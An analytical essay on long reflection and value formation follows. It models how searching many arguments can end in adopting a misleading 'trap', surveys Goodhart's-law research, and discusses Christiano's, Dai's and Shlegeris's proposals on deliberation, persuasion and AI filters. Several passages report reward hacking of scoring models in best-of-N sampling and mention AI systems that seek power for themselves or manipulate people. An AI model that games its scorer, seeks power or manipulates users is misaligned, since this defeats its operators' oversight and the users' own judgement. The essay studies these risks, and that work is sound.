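Let merit follow a standard normal distribution. The average argument then has merit 0, about two thirds lie between −1 and 1, and roughly one in 740 exceeds 3. Anna examines n independent arguments and adopts the most convincing one.

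Suppose first that Anna makes only random errors, so that an argument's convincingness equals its merit plus independent noise, which is also standard normal. Merit and noise vary equally, so on average half of the winning argument's convincingness is merit. The most convincing of 10 arguments has an expected merit of about 1.09, and the most convincing of 1,000 about 2.29. If she judged merit perfectly, these figures would be 1.54 and 3.24. Anna overestimates the winning argument's merit, but she still finds better arguments on average by searching longer.

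Now suppose she judges perfectly with one exception. One argument in 1,000 is a trap, which has an average merit of 0 but convinces anyone who meets it. If she meets no trap, she adopts the best argument she has found. If she meets one, she adopts the trap. The expected merit of her choice is

0.999ⁿ × m(n)

where 0.999ⁿ is the chance of meeting no traps among n arguments and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table adds a check that catches 90% of traps and never rejects a sound argument, which leaves one undetected trap per 10,000 arguments.

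| Arguments examined | Random errors only | Rare traps | Rare traps, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 0 | 1.42 |

With traps and no check, expected merit peaks at about 2.28 after roughly 130 arguments. By 1,000 arguments, Anna has a 63% chance of having adopted a trap. By 10,000 she almost certainly has, and she does no better than if she had picked an argument at random. The check moves the peak to about 900 arguments and raises it to 2.93, but expected merit still falls afterwards, even though Anna has no rivals, audience or deadline in any of these cases.

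### Which assumptions carry the result

Several of the assumptions affect only the numbers. If many of Anna's arguments are variations on each other, she effectively examines fewer than n, and the decline comes later. If traps had an average merit of 2 instead of 0, a long search would end near 2, which is respectable but still worse than stopping at the right time.

The decline depends mainly on the assumptions that traps keep turning up at a steady rate, however experienced Anna becomes, and that a trap beats every sound argument, however good. Suppose instead that each trap is as convincing as a sound argument of merit 3. Among 10,000 arguments, at least one sound argument will almost certainly exceed 3 and beat the traps, so expected merit recovers to about 3.85, and a long search is safer than a moderately long one.

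Much therefore depends on whether the best arguments are more convincing than the most misleading ones. Someone who trusts long reflection might say they are, because a sound argument holds up however often it is examined, while the person reflecting will eventually find the objection that exposes a misleading one. The reply is that sound arguments about values often leave room for doubt, and a misleading argument can be selected because it leaves none.

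### Selecting by a flawed measure

Anna wants merit but can observe only convincingness, so she is choosing by a proxy. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers have worked out when this happens by modeling the measure as the true goal plus an error.

The answer depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that normally distributed errors do little harm. The correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. The paper then considers a heavy-tailed error that follows a power law, so that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the goal lies between 0 and 1, stricter selection first raises the expected value of the goal and then sharply lowers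 it, until it is back where it would be without selection.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the same return to the average for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. An enormous total is then far more likely to come from an enormous error than from great value. Anna's traps are a crude version of this, in which the error is zero for 999 arguments in 1,000 and overwhelming for the other. The paper also proves that if the error is independent and has light enough tails, selection can raise true value without limit, as in the column for random errors.

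Even a measure that looks excellent can be dangerous to push hard. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how small a fraction of candidates one should select:

α ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, selection is safe only down to the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, picking one argument in 1,000 would require about 0.9999995, which no human judge of arguments is likely to reach.

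Light tails do not guarantee safety, because how badly Anna misjudges an argument may depend on its merit. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other values receive no error. Under extreme selection, the winner almost always comes from that middle range, so its true value is no higher than 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a formula for normally distributed goals and errors that may be correlated. If merit has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then among arguments whose convincingness exceeds a high threshold t, expected merit is approximately

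t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With random errors only, a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives the factor of one half in Anna's case. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that merit varies more than the error does, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, worse arguments tend to be more overrated and the factor is −¼. The most convincing of 1,000 arguments then has an expected merit of about −1.15, well below that of an argument picked at random. This could happen if weak positions attract the most ingenious defences because strong ones hardly need defending.

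Experiments on AI systems show similar declines. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities as selection becomes stronger: true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality rises and then falls with standard best-of-N sampling.

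Heavy-tailed errors are not the only explanation for a decline in quality under strong selection. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open scoring models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and searched for strings that one of the models would greatly overrate. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Because other researchers had still seen quality decline under strong selection, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that heavy-tailed scores do not always cause a decline. More samples can keep helping if the scores of correct answers have the dominant tail, which corresponds to the case where the best sound arguments eventually beat the traps.

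Researchers can compare the scores in these experiments with correct answers. To find out which pattern applies to Anna, someone would need a measure of merit that does not rely on what she finds convincing, and nobody has one for questions about ultimate values.

Anna's judgement may also change as she reflects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose stated preferences gradually move towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has shown them. They rank 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that underestimates this effect. Across all versions, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the top-ranked version scores only 986 for satisfaction, while the best available version scores 56,539. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence. Anna faces a similar problem if each argument she accepts changes what she will find plausible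 next, because an early mistake can make later ones more convincing.

### Stopping early

In the model, Anna can avoid most of the damage by stopping after about 130 arguments. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a general justification for this kind of stopping rule in best-of-N sampling. If true quality rises with an answer's score rank up to some point and falls beyond it, then once one more sample stops helping, further samples never help again, so the selector can stop at the first sign of decline.

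Anna would not see the decline, because every argument she adopts is at least as convincing as the one before. She would have to fix the stopping point in advance by guessing how common traps are. If she stops after 130 arguments and one argument in 100 is a trap, expected merit is only 0.7. If one in 100,000 is a trap, expected merit is 2.6, but searching several thousand arguments would have raised it to about 3.5. The right stopping point also varies between questions. *Whether or Where?* notes that the average over easy and hard prompts can have several turning points, and a stopping point that suits the question of whether cruelty is bad may not suit that of how many people should exist.

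Stopping early also gives up much of the proposal's appeal. Christiano gives the simulated person practically unlimited time and computing power because more reflection should bring better answers. If Anna can safely consider only a few hundred arguments, she has little need for a simulation.

### Distrusting arguments that convince too easily

Anna should be suspicious of an argument that seems unanswerable if traps are more common than sound arguments that seem equally strong. Suppose that one argument in 1,000 is still a trap, but that traps range evenly in convincingness from 3 to 5 instead of being irresistible. An argument just below 3 is certainly sound. At 3.5, it has a 36% chance of being a trap and an expected merit of 2.2. At 4, the chance is 79% and the expected merit is 0.8. So above 3, Anna should trust an argument less the more it convinces her.

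A strict cutoff at 3 would remove every trap, but it would also reject the best sound arguments. People have often found important moral conclusions strange at first, and a reflector who rejects the arguments that would change her mind most may never correct her inherited errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a similar problem in language models. Rules that favour familiar-looking answers reduce the exploitation of scoring errors, but they can also reject better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. The paper's proposed alternative, which penalizes unfamiliar answers in a different way, kept improving as N grew.

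Anna could also choose at random among several convincing arguments instead of always taking the top one. With 1,000 arguments and irresistible traps, choosing from the ten most convincing raises her expected merit from 1.19 to about 2.4, because usually only one or two of the ten are traps. With 10,000 arguments, most of the ten are traps and her expected merit drops below 0.5. If there were no traps, choosing this way from 1,000 arguments would lower her expected merit by about 0.6 compared with taking the best one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a smoother version of this method on models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidates, the method helped only modestly, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task performance under every type of error.

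Distrust is also hard to maintain. A trap that convinces everyone might include a convincing explanation of why this argument, unlike the others, deserves an exception. Anna could protect herself by separating belief from action, for example by treating a new argument as merely interesting for a thousand years before letting it affect her output. But the delay only postpones the mistake unless she finds the flaw in the meantime.

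### Independent checkers

If two checks each catch 90% of traps and miss them independently, they leave one undetected trap per 100,000 arguments. With 10,000 arguments, expected merit is then about 3.49, compared with 1.42 for one check. But if the second check misses exactly the same traps as the first, expected merit stays at 1.42.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several imperfect measures of the same goal, because their errors may partly cancel out. The easiest checkers for Anna to make are copies of herself, but their errors would be nearly identical to hers. Copies that had not heard the earlier arguments might notice a gradual slide that she had missed, but a trap that works on her because of how her mind is built would also work on them. People with different backgrounds would be better checkers, but they would also have reputations, alliances and opinions of one another, so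 a sound argument might be rejected because the person defending it was unpopular.

More checkers will also reject more sound arguments, unless they raise as few false alarms as the check in the table. If every checker has a veto, the surviving arguments are the ones nobody minds, which are not necessarily the best ones.

### Letting the reflector learn

Anna might get better at spotting traps. Suppose that at first one argument in 1,000 is a trap that fools her, and that this rate halves after every 100 arguments. She can then expect to fall for 0.2 traps in total, however long she searches, and her expected merit after 10,000 arguments is about 3.15. If the rate halves only after every 1,000 arguments, she can expect to fall for 2 traps, and her expected merit is about 0.5. Learning therefore helps a great deal only if most of it happens before she meets her first trap.

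Anna must discover a mistake before she can learn from it. Someone who adopts a bad diet will probably notice within months, and Anna can use her computer to check proofs and test predictions. She could practise on such questions for centuries before turning to values, but the skills might not carry over, because a bad argument about what matters need not contain a false statement or an invalid step that her training would reveal. The practice might also change her. She may become a more careful judge of the standards she arrived with, or she may come to care mostly about rigour and lose interest in the attachments that made her a good person to ask.

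## People deliberate while AI systems compete for them

Coherent extrapolated volition and Anna's simulation both move reflection into a computer. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano instead considers living people who reflect for themselves, over years or generations, while competition continues around them. He proposes that AI systems compete on their behalf.

Christiano uses "deliberation" to cover thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, resolving disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition covers making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Deliberation lets people become who they want to be and adopt views they really believe, whereas people who compete come under pressure to become good at winning and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best.

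### Pausing and decoupling

In Christiano's examples, two rivals, Alice and Bob, need time to work out what they want and settle their disagreements. They could pause their competition until they finish. The pause would have to cover both fighting and any economic development that could give either of them an advantage later. Otherwise, Alice could build factories during the truce and be ahead when it ended. Christiano does not reject pausing, but he considers it so uncertain and remote that people probably need a stopgap.

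Under decoupling, Alice and Bob go on competing but try to keep the rivalry from affecting what they conclude. Pausing is the special case in which they finish deliberating before they start competing. Even without AI, people can decouple to some extent by competing now and deliberating later, or by leaving the deliberation to their descendants. But if Alice spends thirty years fighting Bob, she will acquire a fighter's loyalties and habits and bring them to the deliberation.

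AI could remove the need for Alice to compete herself. She would have an AI system earn money and protect her while she thinks, and Bob would do the same. When either of them reached a conclusion about what to do, they would tell their AI to use the influence it had accumulated to act on it. At present, someone who withdraws from competition to think falls behind. Once AI systems do nearly all the work, Alice's own efforts would make so little difference that she would lose almost nothing by withdrawing.

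The plan requires intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its operator intends. If the most competitive AI Alice can build seeks power for itself, she must either fall behind Bob or empower a system that will eventually compete with her too. If everyone faces this choice, the future will reflect whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have. Christiano thinks that what humanity does with its future should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI.

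Alice's AI also has to be competent, because even a perfectly loyal system fails to protect her if it loses the war, or if it wins but lets Bob's propaganda reach her. Christiano connects the plan to what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence about as effectively as anyone else can with unaligned AI.

It is unclear how long the arrangement could last. In the comments on the essay, a reader asked about a race to settle space, which might start long before ordinary humans had finished thinking. Christiano replied that waiting in itself would lose very little of the future's value, perhaps a billionth per year. He had imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps as long as a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic. His best guess was that some people would take years or decades, while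 others would quickly reach agreements that protected these slower thinkers from a huge competitive loss. Decoupling might therefore need some of the same cooperation between rivals that is hard to get for a pause.

### Persuasion

An AI can guard Alice's house and savings without affecting what she thinks, but her conversations are harder to guard. She needs to talk to people to reconcile her wishes with theirs, learn what they know and stay sane. To evaluate a view properly, she may also need to hear it defended by someone who takes it seriously. But talking to Bob also lets him choose what she hears, mislead her and play on her fears.

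Alice and Bob then each have a reason to become smarter faster than the other, either to manipulate the other or to avoid being manipulated. That could lead them to hand decisions to AI systems they do not yet trust, even though both would prefer to go slowly. In larger groups, people can also exploit the rules of discussion and fight for everyone's attention. Intent alignment doesn't help here, because an AI that does what Bob wants will help him persuade Alice if he asks it to.

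Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob might deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time. Their AI systems could keep trading, but Alice and Bob couldn't learn from each other. They would also have trouble meeting again, because after a century apart Bob may have decided to treat Alice as an adversary, and she couldn't tell from his friendly greeting whether he had. Christiano thinks it may be very hard to negotiate in good faith with someone who has done this until technology has almost stopped advancing.

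He offers two remedies, which he calls exotic. Alice and Bob could show each other details of what happened while they were apart, or each could join a new community built for the purpose, whose origins the other trusts. Both remedies depend on records that neither party could forge. Full disclosure would also let a rival see which arguments had worked on Alice before.

Alternatively, they could stay in contact and agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Whole societies could adopt such rules, or divide into communities that each had their own. But someone has to define manipulation, and a person who wants power may try to influence the definition. Christiano thinks people may want to reach an agreement relatively early if they begin to suspect this. He expects the process to be messy and doubts that anyone can completely separate deliberation from competition.

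A commenter worried that persuasion might become powerful enough to block deliberation between groups altogether. Small communities whose members trusted one another could still make progress, but outsiders would suspect that any insight these communities offered was an attack. This distrust would block sound arguments as effectively as misleading ones.

Another commenter pointed out that decoupling creates a new target. If Alice's AI does whatever she intends, and her enemy Bob cannot defeat it, he can try to change her intentions. One successful conversation might then win him everything her AI has accumulated.

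Alice may also have no clear intention for the AI to follow. Suppose it reports that Bob has offered a treaty that would give votes to a billion digital copies of his supporters. She has never considered whether copies should vote, and her AI can't confidently infer what she would say. She has to decide before the offer expires, although the arrangement was supposed to let her think without deadlines. The commenter expects such cases to multiply, because competitors gain by making moves their opponents don't understand, and new technology keeps making more of these moves possible. Without strong limits on competition, the people deliberating would soon be overwhelmed. Alice could tell her AI to keep her options open whenever it was unsure, but some offers will force her to choose between them.

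### The changing balance of power

Part of deliberation is negotiation, and its terms depend on who is stronger. Suppose Alice and Bob start talking before either knows who will win, and each has an even chance of ending up with 90% of all resources. An equal split would give each of them the same expected share without the risk, so both have good reason to agree to it. But their AI systems compete much faster than they can talk. If Alice already has her 90% by the time they are ready to sign, she would have to give up 40% of all resources under the agreement.

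They could avoid this by compromising quickly, but a precise agreement made in a hurry might make them deliberate very differently from how they wanted. Christiano suggests a minimal agreement instead. Both could promise to isolate themselves from news of the competition until they had agreed on more. Or they could promise that the winner would divide the resources long after the competition ended, according to a detailed prediction of what the two would have agreed to without knowing the result.

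In his strangest proposal, a victorious Alice simulates a world in which Bob won. If she does this carefully enough, she can't be sure she really won. She might be a simulation run by a victorious Bob, who wants to learn how she would have treated him. She and the simulated Bob can then negotiate as though neither knew who had won.

Christiano says he has no real solution to this problem, though it worries him less than persuasion does. Predicting the agreement raises the same difficulties as coherent extrapolated volition, since someone has to decide which influences the prediction should include. The winner would also control the computer that made the prediction.

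People can also compete over whether to pause, decouple or carry on. A pause would reduce the value of advanced AI or military power, so people who have these may prefer decoupling. Limits on advertising would hurt people with money to spend on it, and a ban on shouting matches would hurt people whose positions are more persuasive when shouted. Both groups have a reason to use these advantages to block the rules while they can. People who only want something from Earth to spread across the universe may prefer not to decouple, because competition tends to favor expansion.

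### What competition does for thinking

Christiano thinks competition currently serves as an important check on deliberation, which even a perfect separation of the two would remove. He describes three people who would escape this check. Alice does not care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it. Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. Charlie is careless, and given enough time he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. In ordinary life, all three would gradually lose influence to more careful people. If their AI systems protected their influence however badly they deliberated, they could devote enormous resources to projects that nobody really likes.

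Competition is a better check on some errors than on others. If Bob's community is wrong about how to build bridges, its bridges will fall down and its rivals will prosper. But a mistake about what makes a life worth living may not hurt the community's ability to compete, and may even help if it makes people work harder. Christiano accepts that competition is neither a reliable safeguard nor the best possible one.

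*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a related check, which it calls a weak but real guardrail. Cultural patterns that hurt the people who hold them tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that sustain them. Successfully separating deliberation from competition would weaken this guardrail by design. A doctrine that told its followers to stop farming could once have starved them, but not if their AI systems kept them fed.

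Christiano proposes that people imitate the check that competition provides without actually competing. A careful deliberator would notice which of their choices would make them lose in open competition, then think hard about whether they still endorsed those choices. He fears that most people, himself included, could not safely do without some outside discipline. Societies might therefore keep harmless kinds of competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live. They might also restrict people temporarily and relax the restrictions once those people had shown reasonable competence. He says his views are unsettled, but overall he remains comfortable with decoupling deliberation from competition.

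### Christiano and Dai on the cost of bad deliberation

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about philosophical problems in AI safety, is less comfortable with this proposal. Christiano says that Dai's comments and conversations largely inspired his treatment of persuasion. In the discussion of the essay, Dai asks whether deliberation has advanced this far only because of competition. Today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment, and he thinks they spread largely by conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match European living standards. If so, perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. Societies without that pressure might slide backwards or drift at random, and nobody knows how to prevent this.

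Dai also asks how much of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly, and he estimates easily more than 50%. Some people might never recover from a bad idea, and others might let someone talk them into one and then ask their AI systems to make it permanent.

Christiano guesses that 10% of potential value will be lost to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to hard ones. Competition might halve the easy losses but would do little to reduce most of the hard ones. He sees the two questions as much the same, because both depend on how many people will go wrong. He sees little evidence that permanent backsliding is common.

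Christiano's version of decoupling combines secure property with a high quality of life for everyone. Dai's worry would be more serious if such security made bad thinking last longer. Christiano offers communist China as a possible example, since it may have changed course only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems. But he sees little evidence for this. In many scenarios of serious backsliding, insecure property and threats of violence seem essential, and his version of decoupling would remove them.

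Dai concedes that direct evidence of permanent backsliding is hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, but he says severe backsliding is already happening. In local policy debates where he lives, personal attacks had become normal, and people gave arguments more or less weight according to the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him had become certain that the American presidential election had been stolen through hacked voting machines, including one he had considered sensible enough to trust with much of his money. He could not talk them out of it, and he asks why Christiano expects almost everyone to recover from such ideas eventually.

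He then suggests how standards of reasoning could drift. People hold beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as a good argument, partly to signal that they are clever or loyal. Fashions in clothes change without the clothes getting better, and standards of reasoning may change in the same way. In the past, some groups happened upon unusually effective standards and then spread their influence by competing successfully. Without competition, standards would keep changing, but nothing would favor the groups whose standards worked.

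New technology can also disrupt standards of reasoning without anyone intending it, and Dai thinks cable news and social media have done so. People could stop this by isolating their deliberation from new technology, but he doubts everyone would choose to. Those who did would start from standards that had already declined, and might never recover what had been lost.

Dai's signalling argument raises a further difficulty for decoupling. He believes that much thinking and talking ultimately serves to gain status, jobs, allies and mates. If AI systems take over pursuing these things, he can't predict how discussion will change, and the past is a poor guide. People might become more honest because lying would no longer benefit them, or they might stop bothering to think carefully. An AI could get Alice money but could not make everyone the most admired person in the room, so competition for status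 would probably survive.

The disagreement affects whether decoupling is worth attempting. On Christiano's numbers, bad deliberation destroys about 20% of potential value, and competition would prevent about 5 percentage points of that loss. Decoupling is then worthwhile if competition would otherwise do more than 5 percentage points of damage through its effect on people's values. Dai does not say how much competition could reduce his 50% figure. If bad deliberation would destroy 60% of potential value and competition could prevent a third of that loss, giving up competition would lose 20 percentage points, and decoupling would look much less worthwhile.

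Neither man has good evidence for his numbers. No society has stayed rich, secure and free of serious rivals for centuries, so history contains no clear case of what either predicts. Dai's examples of decline are real, but they come from a country with plenty of political and economic competition. They suggest that competition does not reliably keep thinking sound, although Dai could reply that only certain kinds of competition do. Christiano's optimism relies on people having time to correct themselves, and he names the ability to lock in a poor view as the main cause of the easy losses. He would therefore restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. He thinks totalitarian governments account for only a small part of this danger, although people usually discuss it in connection with them.

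Dai and Christiano agree that hardly anyone is working on the problem. Dai says that a sane civilization would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it. Christiano thinks the value at stake is comparable to that in AI alignment, and guesses that the investment is 10 to 100 times smaller.

### Would the values that spread best be acceptable?

Christiano's optimism also depends on which ideas win if selection continues. He discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had written about AI tools for persuasion. Christiano calls values "attractive" if they tend to win memetic competition or if people are easily persuaded to adopt them.

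He gives several reasons why attractive values might be acceptable. The values that spread best after a new technology arrives will probably resemble those that spread best just before it, so most of them will already be common. In any zero-sum conflict, one side gains by pushing people towards more attractive values, which tends to introduce those values even where they are not yet common. Values that people find absurd, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, would be at a big disadvantage. Because people think about what they adopt, more intelligent versions of current values may spread better than random bad ones.

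The last reason depends on conditions staying roughly the same. If a new technology changes which values are attractive, people have no particular reason to welcome the values that become popular as a result, so they should care about which technologies arrive and in what order. Christiano thinks this applies beyond persuasion, since anything that changes how people discuss things, including better education, could have the same effect. He suggests that the important factor may be people's skill at persuasion relative to other skills that shape the future. But AI could change this balance abruptly, which is a reason for unusual caution.

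Kokotajlo doubts that values would adapt smoothly. Biological evolution takes thousands of years or more to adjust to a new environment. Ideas reproduce much faster than animals, but if technology changes faster still, conditions may shift again before the values that suit them become common. He thinks this may already be happening. He also notes that few conflicts are zero-sum. The most attractive state of opinion might be one that both sides would regret, just as two parties can each gain votes by making their supporters angrier and leave everyone worse off.

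He also questions the starting assumption, because it is unclear why attractive values should be good, even in a stable environment. False beliefs are often attractive, even though they are easier to correct than values. AI persuasion tools would also make ideologies stronger and harder to leave, and would favor the ones whose adherents control the technology platforms. On education, he sees no sign that recent changes have made people much more rational as a group.

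How much such drift matters depends on how good a drifted future would be. Let an ideal future be worth 1, a future with drifted values v, and the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth 0. Preventing the drift gains 1 − v, and preventing extinction after the drift gains v. Someone who considers these equally important therefore values the drifted future at ½. Someone who considers preventing drift ten times as important values it at 1/11, or about 9%. Christiano finds a ratio of ten very hard to justify, given how uncertain people should be about ethics. But even at equal importance, he thinks someone might achieve much more by working against drift. Many value changes would be irreversible in practice, because the people who came to hold the new values would not want to reverse them.

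### Communities that seal themselves off

People who fear that the outside world will change their values could use AI to keep it out. In *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* (2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagines a future in which AI systems obey people, no dictator has seized power, and everyone has enough to live on. This future also has no central authority that decides how far an AI may help people protect their beliefs from outside influence.

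In this future, contact with strangers is dangerous. AI systems produce media that hold people's attention better than anything today, and social movements use AI to test new versions of their message faster than people could. Today, manipulators mostly study the very rich, because only they are worth the effort. Once AI labor is cheap enough, studying everyone becomes profitable. A person who flirts with you may be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing.

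AI also makes isolation easier. Parents who want to keep mainstream culture away from their children must now check every book and film, and they often settle for inferior substitutes. An AI could write ten thousand novels that reflected the parents' values and were as gripping as any bestseller, teach calculus very well without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children received. Children from closed communities often struggle to find work today, but this would no longer matter if nobody needed a job.

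Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that they will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and gives him detailed advice on filters, lessons and monitoring. Those who follow the advice keep their faith, perhaps for a thousand years. In Christiano's picture of trustworthy moral progress, new generations grow up to think a little differently from their parents. But if medicine had ended ageing, the elders who wrote the congregation's rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

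Shlegeris argues that reflection would not lead most people to see such isolation as a mistake, because they do not want to believe whatever they would believe if they were smarter and better informed. If those beliefs conflict with one at the core of their identity, they will keep the one they have. For example, a devout Christian whose AI concludes that the faith is unfounded will switch to another AI. Shlegeris suspects that his friends expect otherwise because they value truth unusually highly.

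A commenter doubted that people could be kept isolated from honest AIs. The commenter argued that if nobody may sell an AI that prevents its users from ever talking to an honest one, most people will eventually meet an honest AI that cares about them, and it may patiently talk them out of their error. Another participant saw no structural difference between an honest AI that tries to change people's minds and a dishonest one that tries to get their money, so a parent could reasonably want an AI to watch over a child's conversations with either. The outcome would then depend on what the law and the AI companies allowed. Shlegeris admits that his scenario may not happen, but he considers it a natural extension of American tolerance for homeschooling.

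These communities would be well insulated from outside competition, but they would do very little reflecting. They would also create a new form of selection, because communities better able to avoid discussion would be more likely to keep their faith. Suppose ten congregations out of a hundred seal themselves off and never change, while each of the other ninety has a 1% chance per year of abandoning its original faith. After 300 years, about four of the ninety would still hold their original faith, along with all ten of the sealed congregations.

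### AI systems that choose which ideas reach people

Alice faces a milder version of the same choice. To protect her from Bob's manipulation, her AI has to decide which of his messages she sees. The AI that shields her from competition between ideas then has great influence over which ideas she accepts.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that something similar is happening to humanity as a whole. In the past, ideas competed through conversation, gossip, newspapers and the slow judgement of institutions. Recommendation algorithms and generative AI now mediate these channels. If they become the main filter for ideas, they take over the environment in which people form collective goals, even if no AI has tried to seize control. Many of the algorithms promote whatever keeps people engaged, which may differ from what people would endorse on reflection.

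As evidence, Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative and led them to follow more right-wing accounts. The change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. This suggests that removing a filter does not undo its effects, which would matter to someone who planned to compete now and reflect later. The experiment doesn't show how a filter designed to protect people's judgement would affect them.

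Even a loyal filter could hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal AI assistant. A person's values move towards those that best suit current conditions, at a rate w. They also move towards the assistant's picture of the person's values, at a rate α. The assistant updates this picture at a rate λ, so it always describes the person as they were some time ago. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person's values end up behind them by a number of time steps equal to

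(α + λ) / (λw)

Under the simulations' default settings (w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), someone whose assistant has no influence is 20 steps behind. The delay rises to 40 steps when the assistant's influence, α, is 0.1, and to 120 when it is 0.5. If the assistant with α = 0.5 learned five times as fast, the delay would fall to 40 steps.

People in the model would have trouble noticing the problem. They stop using an assistant if its picture of them seems wrong, but that picture is always 1/λ steps behind them (10 steps here), however strongly the assistant influences them. The picture can therefore match the person closely while both fall far behind changing conditions. In one simulation, after conditions changed suddenly and drastically, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, but people with strongly influential ones remained badly adapted and kept using them heavily.

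Tomašev and colleagues treat this delay mainly as a danger, because values that no longer suit the world may become fixed. But part of it could benefit someone who wants insulation. Being 120 steps behind protects a person from becoming ruthless if conditions have changed to reward ruthlessness, but it also keeps them ignorant if conditions have changed because people have learned something important. The model does not separately measure which changes deserve acceptance, and the paper makes no ethical claim that people ought to adapt. The model's numbers also depend on assumed rates of influence, which nobody has measured over decades of use.

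A good filter would need to distinguish learning from manipulation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that are demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test, and show intellectual virtues. It also proposes that societies set up "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, since people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to judge it. These standards would help Alice's AI show that Bob had misquoted a treaty, but not judge whether his vision of a good life deserves her attention.

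Other proposals try to control how opinions change. Chin and colleagues suggest slowing down recommendations to people whose ideology is shifting rapidly, and having outside reviewers inspect random samples of what the systems promote. They also mention algorithms that favor content with appeal across political divides. Slowing recommendations gives people time to test a new idea against other opinions, but it treats sudden insights and sudden delusions alike. Favoring content with broad appeal reduces hostility, but also helps ideas that offend nobody. Sahoo would have citizens' assemblies, rather than companies, set binding rules for whole classes of cultural AI before release, on the grounds that people whose preferences have already changed may see nothing to object to.

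### AI support for philosophical reasoning

In response to Shlegeris, Dai proposes giving people an AI that helps them reason, an approach he calls metaphilosophical paternalism. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. If researchers found a true theory of it, AI systems could use it to correct people's mistakes and defend them against manipulative ideas. Alice's filter could then let through disturbing arguments that are sound and warn her about pleasant ones that aren't. The theory would provide the independent standard of merit that Anna lacked when she encountered her traps.

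Nobody has such a theory, and Dai wants to pause AI development, presumably for several decades at least, until someone does. He hopes the theory would eventually be no more controversial than the standards of mathematics or science now, so that governments would not have to force it on anyone.

One reply was that many people will judge a theory of good reasoning by whether it contradicts their beliefs. The only way to change their minds might be persuasion that would have worked equally well for any other conclusion. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such resistance. People accept new ideas partly according to how well they fit the ideas they already have, and some of what they acquire early, such as norms and goals, determines what seems coherent to them later. For example, people in a community that has learned to regard doubt as a temptation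 will think an AI that encourages doubt is tempting them.

Dai answers that people might find the theory attractive anyway. Its unwelcome implications might also become clear only after far more computation than anyone could carry out at first, so people could accept the theory before they knew which of their beliefs it would overturn. That might secure agreement, but some would feel tricked when they learned the results. If people did reject the theory, Dai would use it to work out what to do about them, and it might even justify persuasion that works regardless of truth, or centrally imposed rules. But people who had rejected the theory probably wouldn't accept its conclusions about how to treat them.

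Another participant doubted that a good theory exists. Dai concedes that this is plausible but would find it very strange, because it would mean that most philosophical questions have no agreed way to tell good arguments from bad ones, even with unlimited time. He points out that many people say morality is subjective, but almost nobody says that this claim is itself subjective. If a long search failed, he would hope to at least learn why, and use that to decide how to protect people from extremely persuasive AI.

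## The Long Reflection: stopping competition for a whole civilization

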